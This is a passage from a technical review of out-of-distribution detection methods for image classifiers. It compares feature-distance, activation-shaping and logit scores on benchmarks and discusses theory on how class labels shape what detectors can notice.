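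ODIN's extra work seems to bring little improvement over MSP. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, *RankOOD* (2025) reports an FPR95 on far OOD of 34.2% for ODIN and 35.4% for MSP. On near OOD, ODIN is clearly worse, at 66.8% against 54.8%.

### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis score, from 2018, measures how far an input's features lie from the average features of the nearest class. The calculation, which Müller and Hein set out, needs labelled training data.

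1. Compute the features h(x) of every training image, and average them within each class c to get a mean μ_c.
2. Subtract the class mean from each training feature vector, and estimate one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
3. For a new input, compute its distance to each class and take the smallest:

d_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

S(x) = −min_c d_c(x)

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary widely. The method assumes that each class's features are Gaussian, with the same covariance for every class. A later variant, relative Mahalanobis, also fits one Gaussian to the whole training set and subtracts the distance to it from the distance to each class. This is meant to help detect near-OOD inputs.

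The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN), from 2022, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes and needs no labels. It rescales every feature vector to length 1, and the score is the negative of the distance from the new input's vector to the k-th nearest training vector. But KNN must store the training features and search them for every input. *TriScore* reports that the features for ImageNet take up between 3.9 and 15.5 gigabytes, depending on the network. In the paper's timing test on CIFAR-10, KNN took 380 seconds and the energy score took 27 seconds.

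### A confident point far from the data

A network with two features can show what distances add. Suppose the cat logit equals the first feature and the dog logit equals minus the first feature, so the second feature affects neither logit. Four training images of cats have features (5, 2), (7, 2), (6, 1) and (6, 3). Four images of dogs have the same features with the sign of the first reversed. An unfamiliar image has features (7, −6).

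The new image's logits are 7 for cat and −7 for dog, so the classifier assigns cat a probability above 99.999%. The cat mean is (6, 2). The shared covariance matrix has 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the Mahalanobis distance is twice the squared ordinary distance. The new image's Mahalanobis distance from the cat mean is 2 × (1² + 8²) = 130.

| Quantity | Training images | Unfamiliar image |
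|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 5 to 7 | 7 |
| Negative energy | 5 to 7 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance to nearest class | 2 | 130 |
| Distance to nearest other training feature | 1.4 | 7.1 |

Any energy threshold that accepts the training images also accepts the unfamiliar one. Either distance flags it easily. (The last row uses k = 1 and skips the rescaling to length 1, which would change the numbers but not the result.)

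Real networks can have many features like the second one. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which its features can change without affecting any logit. ViT-B/16, a common transformer for images, has only 768 features, so it may have no such direction. But energy condenses the model's thousand logits into one number, so very different feature vectors can still have the same energy.

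### When feature length misleads the distance

The Mahalanobis score works well on some networks and badly on others, and a more accurate classifier is not always a better detector. On NINCO, a near-OOD set for ImageNet, Müller and Hein measured the score's FPR95 at 31.3% for a ViT with 84.5% accuracy and 58.2% for SwinV2-B, another transformer, with 87.1% accuracy.

They traced the difference to feature length. In SwinV2-B, length varied much more within and between classes than the Gaussian assumption allows. Images with longer feature vectors got larger distances, whether or not they were familiar. Many OOD images had fairly short features, so they got small distances and passed as ID.

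The fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before the first step. On SwinV2-B, this reduced a measure of how far the classes' variances depart from the shared one from 0.26 to 0.12. On the ViT, the measure was already 0.05 and did not change. Normalisation can improve detection substantially. In the comparison in *CORE*, it raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score from 74.5% to 83.6%, and on an ImageNet ResNet-50 from 63.6% to 82.5%.

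Normalisation can, in principle, hide outliers that differ from the training data only in the length of their feature vector. In the two-feature example, an input at (60, 20) lies in exactly the same direction as the cat mean (6, 2), so Mahalanobis++ accepts it, although the plain Mahalanobis score flags it. The results suggest that on most networks such misses matter less than the errors that normalisation removes.

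KNN already normalises the features, but in high dimensions a few training points can become nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of inputs, including unfamiliar ones, which then look closer to the training data than they should. KNN may also need many stored examples. On an ImageNet ViT, its AUROC fell from 77.8% with all the training features to 44.8%, worse than guessing, with 1% of them.

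### ViM, an extra logit for "none of these"

*ViM* (2022) gives softmax an extra class for unknown inputs by turning an unusual feature vector into an additional logit. The method first finds the directions in which the training features vary most. For a new input, r(x) is the length of the part of its features outside those directions, and the extra logit is α·r(x). The constant α makes the average extra logit on the training data equal to the average maximum logit. Ranking inputs by the softmax probability of the extra class gives the same order as the score

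S(x) = −E(x) − α·r(x)

with E(x) the energy at T = 1. In the two-feature example, the main direction is the first feature, so r(x) is the size of the second. It averages 2 on the training images, where the maximum logit averages 6, which gives α = 3. The training images score between −3 and 3. The unfamiliar image scores 7 − 18 = −11, so ViM flags it even though its energy looks normal.

ViM needs training features but no labels, and it stores only a summary of those features. It uses only the length of the leftover part, so it cannot flag an input whose leftover part has an ordinary length but an unusual direction. It can also do worse than energy alone. *CORE* reports that, with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, ViM reached an AUROC of 72.0% on CIFAR-10 images, against 79.2% for energy.

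### Changing the activations before computing energy

Other methods keep the energy formula but change the features that go into the last layer. They are based on the observation that unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few abnormally large activations, which can raise a logit as much as a familiar pattern does.

ReAct, from 2021, replaces each activation hᵢ by min(hᵢ, c), where c is a high percentile of the activations on ID data. Suppose a class gives each of three features a weight of 1. A familiar image with features (3, 3, 3) and an unfamiliar one with (8, 1, 0) both have a logit of 9. With c = 3.5, the first logit stays at 9 and the second falls to 4.5.

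SCALE, from 2024, multiplies the whole feature vector by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the activations divided by the sum of the largest ones. If "largest" means the top third, r is 9/3 = 3 for the familiar image and 9/8 = 1.125 for the unfamiliar one. The multipliers are about 20 and 3, so the familiar image, whose activation is more evenly spread, gets far lower energy. ASH, an earlier related method, sets activations below a percentile to zero, and one version also rescales the rest.

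Neither ReAct nor SCALE measures distance from the training data. In the two-feature example, ReAct with c = 7 would leave the unfamiliar image unchanged. Both methods also rely on a pattern of activations that not every network has. ReLU networks have many activations at or near zero and a few large ones, while the features of transformers are spread more evenly around zero. On an ImageNet ViT, *CORE* reports an AUROC of 36.8% for ASH and 71.0% for SCALE, both below the 79.3% for plain energy, and 81.8% for ReAct.

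### CORE: the part of the features that the prediction ignores

*CORE* separates each feature vector into two parts with respect to the predicted class ŷ. One part lies along that class's weight vector and determines its logit. The other is whatever remains:

h_∥ = (h · w_ŷ / ‖w_ŷ‖²) w_ŷ

h_⊥ = h − h_∥

The remainder h_⊥ has no effect on the predicted class's logit, but images of the same class tend to have remainders that point in similar directions. CORE averages these directions over the training images of each class. Its second score is the cosine of the angle between a new input's remainder and the average direction for its predicted class. In the two-feature example, the cat images' remainders point up and the unfamiliar image's points down, so the cosine is 1 for the cat images and −1 for the unfamiliar image. CORE standardises this cosine and the negative energy using their means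 and standard deviations on ID data, then adds them.

CORE had the highest average AUROC of the seventeen scores over the five settings, at 84.9%, against 83.6% for Mahalanobis++ and 80.6% for energy. It came first on all three ImageNet networks. With about 13 labelled training images per class, its AUROC was within one point of its result with the full training set.

CORE's results are weaker elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, ComboOOD, which combines Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, beat CORE by 5.6 points with one network and 4.3 with another. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data for a CIFAR-100 classifier, CORE's AUROC was 77.4%, nearly two points below plain energy. If new classes resemble known ones closely enough, their remainders probably point the same way. On the ImageNet ViT, CORE raised AUROC by five points over energy, but its FPR95 was slightly worse, at 61.8% against 60.7%.

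*CORE* argues that its two scores should fail on different inputs because the two parts of the features are perpendicular. This is only partly true. The remainder is perpendicular to one class's weights, but it can still affect the other classes' logits, which energy also uses. The measured correlation between the two scores was 0.30 to 0.40, which is low enough for combining them to help, but they are not independent.

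### Catalyst: rescaling with what pooling discards

Convolutional networks usually obtain their final features by averaging. Each channel, roughly a detector for one kind of pattern, produces a small grid of activations across the image, and the network keeps only the grid's mean. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, use statistics of the grid before this step. They take each channel's mean, standard deviation or maximum, clip it at a threshold as ReAct does, and add the results over all channels to get a factor γ(x). The new score is the old one multiplied by γ:

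S′(x) = γ(x) · S(x)

With energy as the old score and the channel maximum as the statistic, the method lowered average FPR95 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 35.5% to 16.6%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the version with channel means lowered average FPR95 from 57.5% to 28.4%, and to 17.0% when applied to ReAct. SCALE, the best earlier method in that comparison, had 21.9%, which is 4.9 percentage points higher. Hassan and colleagues report this difference as a relative reduction of 22%.

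With channel means and no clipping, γ is the sum of the features, which grows with the length of the feature vector. Catalyst should therefore work best on networks where unfamiliar images activate the final layers weakly. Müller and Hein's results show that whether this happens varies between networks. Hassan and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, whose grids have no direct counterpart in a transformer.

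The gains were also small on near-OOD data. In the test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE, which is a weak baseline on CIFAR-10. Most of the ImageNet evidence comes from scenes, textures and plants, so we can infer little from it about new classes that resemble known ones.

### TriScore: removing the average logits

The first part of *TriScore* is the correction described earlier, which subtracts each class's average logit on ID validation images before computing energy. On its own, it did not improve AUROC, which averaged 81.3% across four ImageNet networks with the correction and 81.8% without it.

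The full method adds two other signals. The first estimates the smallest change in the late features that would close the gap between the largest logit and the next largest logits. The second compares the predicted probabilities for the image, a mirrored copy and a slightly cropped copy. TriScore standardises all three signals on ID data and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual for the current input.

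The combination is designed to detect adversarial images. It had the highest AUROC of sixteen detectors on each of the four networks, averaged over ten kinds of attack, though the values were only 62% to 72%. An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it. On ordinary OOD images, its average AUROC was 82.7%, and seven of the fifteen other detectors did better. It also needs three forward and three backward passes per image.

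### How the rankings change

OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, is still the usual way to compare these scores. The table gives AUROC in percent. The CIFAR columns come from the OpenOOD leaderboard, as reproduced in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The ImageNet columns average the ResNet-50 results from *TriScore*, published in October 2026.

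| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 80.6 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH is the best of the three on ImageNet and by far the worst on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, altering the activations helps mainly with far OOD, where ASH gains 6.2 points over energy, compared with 2.3 on near OOD. KNN shows an even sharper contrast on the same ResNet-50. It scores 97.1% on Textures, against 88.7% for energy, but only 62.6% on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set where energy scores 72.1%.

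The choice of network matters at least as much. The next table shows AUROC on ImageNet from the same October 2026 tests, averaged over the near and far groups. RegNet is a convolutional network and Swin-T is a transformer. GEN, a logit score from 2023, measures the uncertainty of the softmax probabilities with a generalised form of entropy.

| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
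| MSP | 80.6 | 87.1 | 79.8 | 81.5 |
| Maximum logit | 83.0 | 91.9 | 75.9 | 80.2 |
| ODIN | 82.1 | 89.4 | 70.2 | 70.7 |
| GEN | 83.3 | 92.8 | 83.8 | 85.0 |
| KNN | 80.6 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 80.5 |
| ViM | 82.4 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| ReAct | 85.5 | 83.6 | 77.5 | 81.9 |
| SCALE | 88.9 | 91.1 | 67.0 | 70.7 |
| TriScore | 80.0 | 89.3 | 80.0 | 81.4 |

SCALE goes from first on ResNet-50 to last on ViT-B/16. GEN and ViM don't drop like this. CADRef has the best average in the full comparison, 87.1%. This 2025 method measures how far features differ from their class average, taking the classifier's weights into account. *TriScore* did not test Mahalanobis++ or CORE, so these figures don't show which of the newer methods is best.

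Even with the same architecture, the ranking of OOD scores depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their ImageNet training. The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variance in AUROC. The interaction between score and training method explained another 21%, far more than the score or the training method did alone.

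SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but it did best on those trained with the standard recipe or something close to it, and its results varied widely on the others. Strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, changes the activation patterns that SCALE and ReAct rely on. GRAM, a 2020 score based on correlations between activations in many layers, came second and was more consistent. For networks trained in unusual ways, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, including KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis.

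They also measured how well each score separates ID images from OOD images when the classifier gets the ID images wrong. MSP's AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified ID images but only 67.7% for misclassified ones. For KNN the figures were 89.1% and 84.0%. A system that uses MSP will therefore flag many difficult but familiar images as new, which may be acceptable if a person would have to check them anyway.

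Rozumnyi and colleagues show that the best score for a fixed network depends on the test set. For EVA02-L, a large transformer, seven different scores each had the lowest FPR95 on at least one of fifteen OOD sets. Mahalanobis++ was best on seven of the sets, more than any other score. On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures that they collected, Mahalanobis++ or its relative version was best for six of eight supervised networks. But changing the score does not solve these hardest cases. The lowest FPR95 that any of the eight networks reached was 64.4%, and the second-best score for that network was only 2.8 points worse.

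The table below is a starting point for ordinary, varied image data. All of these scores can fail on single-domain data, which a later section covers.

| What you have | Try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the logits | GEN, with energy and MSP for comparison | Cannot flag unusual features that produce ordinary logits |
| A ReLU network with standard ImageNet training, and access to its features | SCALE or ReAct | Unreliable after a change of architecture, training method or dataset |
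| A transformer or an unusual training method, with labelled training data | Mahalanobis++ | Ignores feature length and needs enough data to estimate the covariance |
| Training data without labels | ViM | Can do worse than energy when the new classes resemble the known ones |
| About a dozen labelled images per class | CORE | Little or no gain over energy on very similar classes |

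## What labelled classes teach the detector

If a network discards a difference between two images, no score computed from that network can reflect it. Which differences the network keeps depends on its training, and so, for an ordinary classifier, on the class labels.

### What the loss forces the network to keep

Suppose a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog produce the same features. The classifier must then give both the same probabilities. If cat gets p, dog gets at most 1 − p, so the two losses add up to at least −log p − log(1 − p). This sum is smallest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.39, or 0.69 per picture. To reach a lower loss, the network must give the two pictures different features. The same holds for any two classes, so an accurate classifier of a hundred classes needs features that separate each class from the other ninety-nine.

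The loss measures only how well the network tells the known classes apart. A property of the input that doesn't help with this may survive training or disappear, as discussed in the next section.

Features learned this way can still help detect a class the network has never seen. In a simple example, a network's cat logit is the sum of three feature activations, for whiskers, pointed ears and slit pupils, and its dog logit is the sum of three others. A clear picture of a cat activates the three cat features at 3 each and none of the dog features, so the logits are 9 and 0. A rabbit activates the whisker feature at 3, and its ears activate one feature of each class at 1, so its logits are 4 and 1. Negative energy is 9.0 for the cat and 4.0 for the rabbit, so a threshold between these values flags the rabbit, even though the network has no feature for rabbits.

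### Detecting what is missing

The familiarity hypothesis holds that classifiers detect new classes mainly by responding to the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all to the presence of new ones. Activation counts are consistent with this. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about ten features on average had activations above 1 for images from the known classes, compared with about six for images from the other four.

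A more detailed test used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object. Researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including aeroplanes, birds and dogs, and held out seven others, including cats, cars and buses. They blurred the object in each picture and left the background sharp to see which features depended on the object. Blurring lowered some activations and raised others.

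The researchers then took the held-out image with the lowest maximum logit and compared each feature's contribution with its usual contribution on known images. The logit was about 7.5 lower than usual. Features that respond to a familiar object and count in favour of the predicted class accounted for 6.2 of this difference. Another 1.1 came from features that grow stronger when the object is missing and count against the class. All other object-related features contributed only 0.2. That image is an extreme case, but the first group of features also explained nearly all the variation in the score across all 857 held-out images.

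If the hypothesis is right, logit scores should fail in predictable ways. A cat half hidden behind a sofa may activate only one of its three features, so the detector may flag it as new. A picture of a cat and a rabbit can keep its cat logit of 9, so the detector accepts it despite the rabbit. A new class that shares most of its visible parts with a known one will hardly lower the logit. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) calls this last case the "familiarity trap", because the classifier confuses the new class with a known one at high confidence.

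The hypothesis applies less well to scores that measure distances between features, because these scores can detect an unusual feature even when the logits are ordinary. It also fits best for networks that produce weak activations on unfamiliar images, which not all networks do.

### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

If weak evidence for the known classes is the signal, a network that recognises those classes more reliably should also be a better detector. But a very accurate classifier could be a worse detector if it has fitted its features too closely to the known classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Recognition*, tested this by training a small network on subsets of the classes in several datasets and holding out the rest. They used MSP and two versions of a method that learns, for each class, a point in feature space to represent everything outside that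 class. Across all combinations of method and dataset, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

Part of this correlation must come from the datasets themselves. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from held-out digits, while TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, is hard in both respects. Vaze and colleagues ran a fairer test that kept the data fixed and varied the network. They used classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k and two sets of 1,000 new ImageNet categories, one similar in meaning to the known classes and one dissimilar. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar categories and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family, which differs mainly in depth, it was at least 0.99 for both, but this result comes from only five networks.

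One network, ViT-B/16, detected new classes better than its accuracy would suggest. But it was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes categories from the sets meant to be unseen, so its result is weak evidence about how accuracy relates to detection.

Vaze and colleagues applied this result by raising the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. They trained it longer, varied the training images more and used label smoothing, which replaces the all-or-nothing target label with a slightly softer one. They also replaced MSP with the maximum logit. This simple detector beat the best published results on four of six standard benchmarks.

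Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the measurements because it relies on calibration, which only concerns inputs from the known classes. They argue that cross-entropy, given unlimited data, produces calibrated probabilities, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. More accurate models should come closer to this ideal, so their low confidence should be a better sign of a new class. But a perfectly calibrated classifier of cats and dogs could give a rabbit any probability of being a cat.

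Some of the benefit of higher accuracy probably comes simply from fewer familiar images looking doubtful. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, MSP's AUROC was 90.7% for correctly classified ID images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. If those two figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would lift the overall AUROC from 83.8% to 86.1%, with no change in how the classifier treats unfamiliar images.

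Later work also found accuracy to be a less reliable guide across different networks. With the Mahalanobis score, for instance, SwinV2-B was far worse at detection than the ViT, despite being the more accurate classifier. Vaze and colleagues did not test that score, so this result limits their conclusion more than it contradicts it.

### A graph model of what labels add

Accuracy varies among networks that were all trained with labels, so finding out what labels contribute requires training the same network with and without them. Du and colleagues did this. They also developed a theory that treats the training data as a graph and predicts when labels should help most.

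1. Every training image, in every altered version (cropped, blurred or recoloured), is a point in the graph.
2. Without labels, two points have a strong connection if they are likely to be altered versions of the same original image.
3. With labels, points from the same class get an additional connection.
4. The main eigenvectors of the matrix of connections, suitably normalised, give each point its features. Strongly connected points get similar features.
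5. An OOD image gets features that reflect its similarity to the ID images, and the network doesn't train on it.
6. A linear classifier then separates ID from OOD features as well as it can. The theory compares its error with and without labels.

The fourth step resembles real training. Du and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to minimising a contrastive loss, which pulls the features of connected images together and pushes the features of randomly chosen images apart.

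Suppose the known classes are two cat breeds, Ragdoll and Sphynx, and the new class is a third, Scottish Fold. Without labels, pictures of all three may be so densely connected that their features overlap. Training with labels pulls the features of each known breed into a tight group, which can leave the Scottish Folds outside both. Pictures of dogs have few connections to pictures of cats, so the features separate them even without labels, and adding labels helps little.

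The theorem expresses this as a lower bound on G, the reduction in error due to labels. In simplified form,

G ≥ Cφ/(N + M) · [1 + ‖B‖²(2N² − ‖A‖²)] · ‖q‖²

N and M are the numbers of ID and OOD points, φ is the weight given to the labels, and C is a positive constant. A contains the connections among ID points without labels, B contains those between OOD and ID points, and q contains those between each ID point and the labelled classes. Double bars denote the overall size of a matrix. Because ‖A‖² is always below 2N², the bound rises as OOD points become more closely connected to ID points. It also rises when the unlabelled ID points are less closely connected to each other.

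G compares upper limits on the two errors, and the errors themselves could behave differently. Du and colleagues checked the actual errors on a small artificial graph with three classes of 40 points each. Labels cut the error from 0.09 to zero for near OOD points, while the error for far points was zero with or without labels.

### The same network with and without labels

For the test on real images, Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 twice, using the contrastive loss both times but the label terms only once. They then fitted a linear probe, a single linear layer that learns to separate ID features from OOD features.

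The probe needs OOD examples to learn from. In the first version of the test, it learned from three quarters of each OOD dataset and was tested on the remaining quarter. Labels raised AUROC on CIFAR-10, the near set, from 85.9% to 89.0%. On SVHN, AUROC was practically 100% with or without labels. In the second version, the probe learned from 300,000 unrelated images and none from the OOD test sets. Labels raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 12.3 points, to 67.7%, and on the far sets by about 6 points.

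These gains show that labels make ID and OOD images easier to distinguish by their features, but not how well a detector would perform without outliers to learn from. In the second version, FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was still 91.1% with labels, compared with 94.5% without them.

In an additional test, Du and colleagues avoided the problem by computing a nearest-neighbour score, which requires no OOD examples, on the same features. The table gives AUROC in percent, first without labels and then with them.

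| OOD test set | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset (near) | 82.0 → 90.9 | 58.6 → 74.3 |
| SVHN | 88.1 → 97.8 | 93.9 → 86.3 |
| Textures | 78.3 → 92.9 | 61.7 → 81.1 |
| Places365 | 86.9 → 92.7 | 70.7 → 85.3 |
| LSUN-Resize | 85.9 → 92.8 | 57.9 → 85.9 |
| LSUN-Crop | 93.2 → 95.0 | 75.5 → 83.2 |

Labels help in eleven of the twelve cases, mostly by a wide margin. This comparison is probably the best evidence that labels improve detection, because the network, the type of loss and the score stay the same. It gives much less support to the claim that labels help most with near OOD. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the near set gains 15.7 points and the far sets gain 12.4 on average, but the largest gain of all, 28 points, is on LSUN-Resize, a far set. With CIFAR-10, the corresponding gains are 9.0 and 7.8 points.

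The exception is SVHN, where labels lower AUROC by 7.5 points with CIFAR-100 as ID data, although the theorem implies that labels should never hurt. The theorem assumes a probe that has learned where the OOD features lie, whereas a nearest-neighbour score is computed without that information. Training with labels may also have removed visual information that made house numbers easy to recognise.

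### Label blindness

Yang and colleagues, who introduced the adjacent OOD test, also argue that detectors trained without labels must fail under certain conditions. Their argument uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures in bits how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b and is zero when the two are independent.

Assume that an image x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. In a photograph of a face, x₁ might be the person's identity and x₂ the expression. The network trains on a task y₁ that depends only on x₁, such as recognising two altered copies of the same portrait. Training is supposed to produce features z that contain everything needed for the task and minimise

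L = I(x; z) − β · I(z; y₁)

The first term penalizes every bit the features retain about the image, and the second rewards every bit that is useful for the task, with β setting the size of the reward. This trade-off is known as the information bottleneck.

Suppose there are eight equally common people, two equally common expressions and β = 2. Identity takes 3 bits and expression takes 1. Features that record only identity have a loss of 3 − 2 × 3 = −3. Features that record both have a loss of 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, which is worse because the extra bit increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. The best features therefore contain no information about expression, a result known as the label-blindness theorem.

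Choosing which expressions count as known doesn't help. Since identity and expression are independent, a training set limited to happy and angry faces has the same mixture of identities as surprised faces do. Known and new expressions then produce the same distribution of features, so any score computed from those features has an AUROC of 50%.

Real tasks are rarely independent of the labels, so Yang and colleagues extend the argument with Fano's inequality, a standard result that links missing information to errors. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this image OOD?", it takes the form

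H(e) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

where y is the correct answer, e is the probability of error, H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, and H(e) is the same measure for a yes-or-no event of probability e. If half the inputs are OOD, H(y) is 1 bit. Features that supply only 0.1 bits about the answer then leave an error rate of at least 32%, however clever the score.

### How far the theorem reaches

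The information bottleneck is the weak point, because the losses used in practice have no explicit term that penalises retained information. Yang and colleagues rely on earlier work claiming that deep networks compress their inputs anyway, but researchers dispute how general this is. Also, I(x; z) is usually infinite in a deterministic network with continuous features, so one has to add noise or round the features before it makes sense to minimise it.

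The conclusion doesn't follow without compression, because a network trained to recognise people might keep information about their expressions if nothing removes it. A safer reading, which doesn't depend on compression, is that unlabelled training doesn't guarantee that a network will keep the information a particular set of labels needs.

The argument also partly applies to labels. Training on happy and angry faces preserves the features that separate the two, but a surprised face may differ from both in other features. Labels therefore ensure that the detector is sensitive to some differences in expression, but not that it will detect every new expression.

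How much this matters depends on whether new classes that closely resemble the known ones will appear. Yang and colleagues prove that a finite random sample can always miss some class. They also give the more telling example of a medical dataset, which cannot include diseases that emerge after it is assembled. But if the only aim is to detect that some disease is present, mistaking a new disease for a known one may be acceptable.

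### Held-out faces, cars and food

The adjacent OOD test measures how bad the problem is in practice. Yang and colleagues used three datasets, covering seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. For each dataset, they held out a random quarter of the classes, trained on the rest, and repeated this three times with different splits.

The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for MSP from a labelled classifier and for several detectors that don't use the ID labels. SimCLR, a self-supervised method, trains a network to match two altered copies of the same image. Rotation training teaches a network to predict how far an image has been turned. The diffusion detector hides parts of an image, fills them in with a generative model trained on ID data, and measures how much the result differs from the original.

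| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled classifier, MSP | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |

On faces and cars, all the unlabelled detectors are close to guessing. But the SimCLR detector trained on faces had an AUROC of 99.7% against CIFAR-10 images, which are far OOD. So a detector can be nearly perfect on a conventional benchmark and still be close to guessing on held-out classes of its own dataset.

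The labelled classifier is better but still poor. Its FPR95 was 88.2% on faces, 88.8% on cars and 81.1% on food, so at the usual threshold it would accept more than four in five images of new classes. The conditions were difficult, since the images were only 64 pixels wide and the car dataset has about 42 training images per class.

The comparison also isolates the effect of labels less well than the one by Du and colleagues, because the labelled and unlabelled detectors differ in both training and score. A nearest-neighbour score on the labelled classifier's features would have shown how much of the gap comes from the labels.

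Results on more varied images were less one-sided. With held-out CIFAR-10 classes, SimCLR with nearest neighbours reached 77.6% and the labelled classifier 85.3%, though results varied by several points between splits. With CIFAR-100, they reached 68.8% and 78.3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that classes such as airplane and dog look so different that SimCLR learns to separate them without labels. If so, labels help most when the classes share almost everything except the property that defines them.

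### Labels borrowed from captions

Yang and colleagues also tested CLIPN, a zero-shot detector, which needs no training on the ID images. It builds on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and uses the names of the known classes. CLIPN's score can be computed in three ways, and AUROC depended strongly on which one they used.

| CLIPN score | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 58.7 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
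| Compete to win | 47.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Agree to differ | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

The best score beats the labelled classifier on cars and food, where its FPR95 is 56.6% and 53.9%, roughly 30 points lower than the classifier's. On faces it is worse than guessing, and no other version gets far above 50%.

The captions in CLIPN's training data probably explain this result. Many name a dish or the make and model of a car, much as the labels in the two test datasets do. But the word "angry" often accompanies pictures with no face in them, such as a clenched fist. The captions act as a very large number of loose labels, so CLIPN is not really a detector without labels. These loose labels help when they match the distinctions the task requires.

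The original training data for CLIPN's network may also have included many of the held-out car models, in which case they are absent from the list of known classes but not new to the network. The same complication applies to the ViT in the accuracy experiments. This helps someone who only wants to reject cars that aren't on a list, but it makes CLIPN's result a poor guide to objects that didn't exist when the captions were collected.

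### Labels in density models

Density models can learn without labels, so they offer another way to test what labels do. JEM adds labels by combining a density objective with cross-entropy. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) trained energy-based models with and without a cross-entropy term, using three training methods on two image and two tabular datasets. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the proportion of OOD inputs.

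On natural OOD data, such as images from other datasets or held-out classes, adding labels improved this measure by an average of 29.6% relative to its value without them, but the results varied widely. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the gains were between 34% and 51%. On CIFAR-10, labels brought no consistent benefit, with changes of −10.8%, +7.3% and −1.2% for the three training methods.

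On artificial inputs, such as random noise and images of a single colour, adding labels made detection 11.7% worse on average. The models with a stronger cross-entropy term assigned rapidly increasing density to inputs far from the training data. Elflein and colleagues compare this to Hein and colleagues' proof that ReLU networks grow more confident far from the training data. With labels, the model seems to learn more about the content of images and less about where the training data end.

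In a second experiment, Elflein and colleagues avoided the conflict between the two objectives by first training an ordinary classifier, then fitting the density model to its features instead of the pixels. This improved detection by 53.7% on natural OOD data and by 11.0% on artificial inputs. All three training methods gained about 50% on CIFAR-10's natural OOD sets. Labels helped more when used to learn the features than when used in an extra term in the density model's loss.

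Some of this benefit can be had without labels. When Elflein and colleagues narrowed the network at several points to a fifth as many channels, detection on CIFAR-10's natural OOD sets improved by 15% to 20%. A classifier's features may therefore help partly because they omit fine visual detail.

### Do more classes always help?

With more classes, the network has more distinctions to learn, and an unfamiliar input also has more chances to resemble a known class. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, isolate the second effect in a model with fixed features.

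In their model, each of the k known classes is a Gaussian cloud of features with a variance of 1 in every direction. The OOD features form a similar cloud centred at the origin. Every class mean lies at distance r from the origin, and the directions of the means are at right angles to each other, so any two classes are √2·r apart. The score adds up the input's closeness to each class mean μᵢ:

S(x) = Σᵢ exp(−½‖x − μᵢ‖²)

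In this model, S(x) is proportional to the true density of the ID data. Morteza and Li measure detection by D, the average score of ID inputs minus that of OOD inputs. Let A(γ) be the average closeness of inputs from a cloud to a point at distance γ from the cloud's centre. An ID input contributes A(0) for its own class and A(√2·r) for each of the k − 1 others, while an OOD input contributes A(r) for every class. Therefore

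D = A(0) − A(r) + (k − 1) · [A(√2·r) − A(r)]

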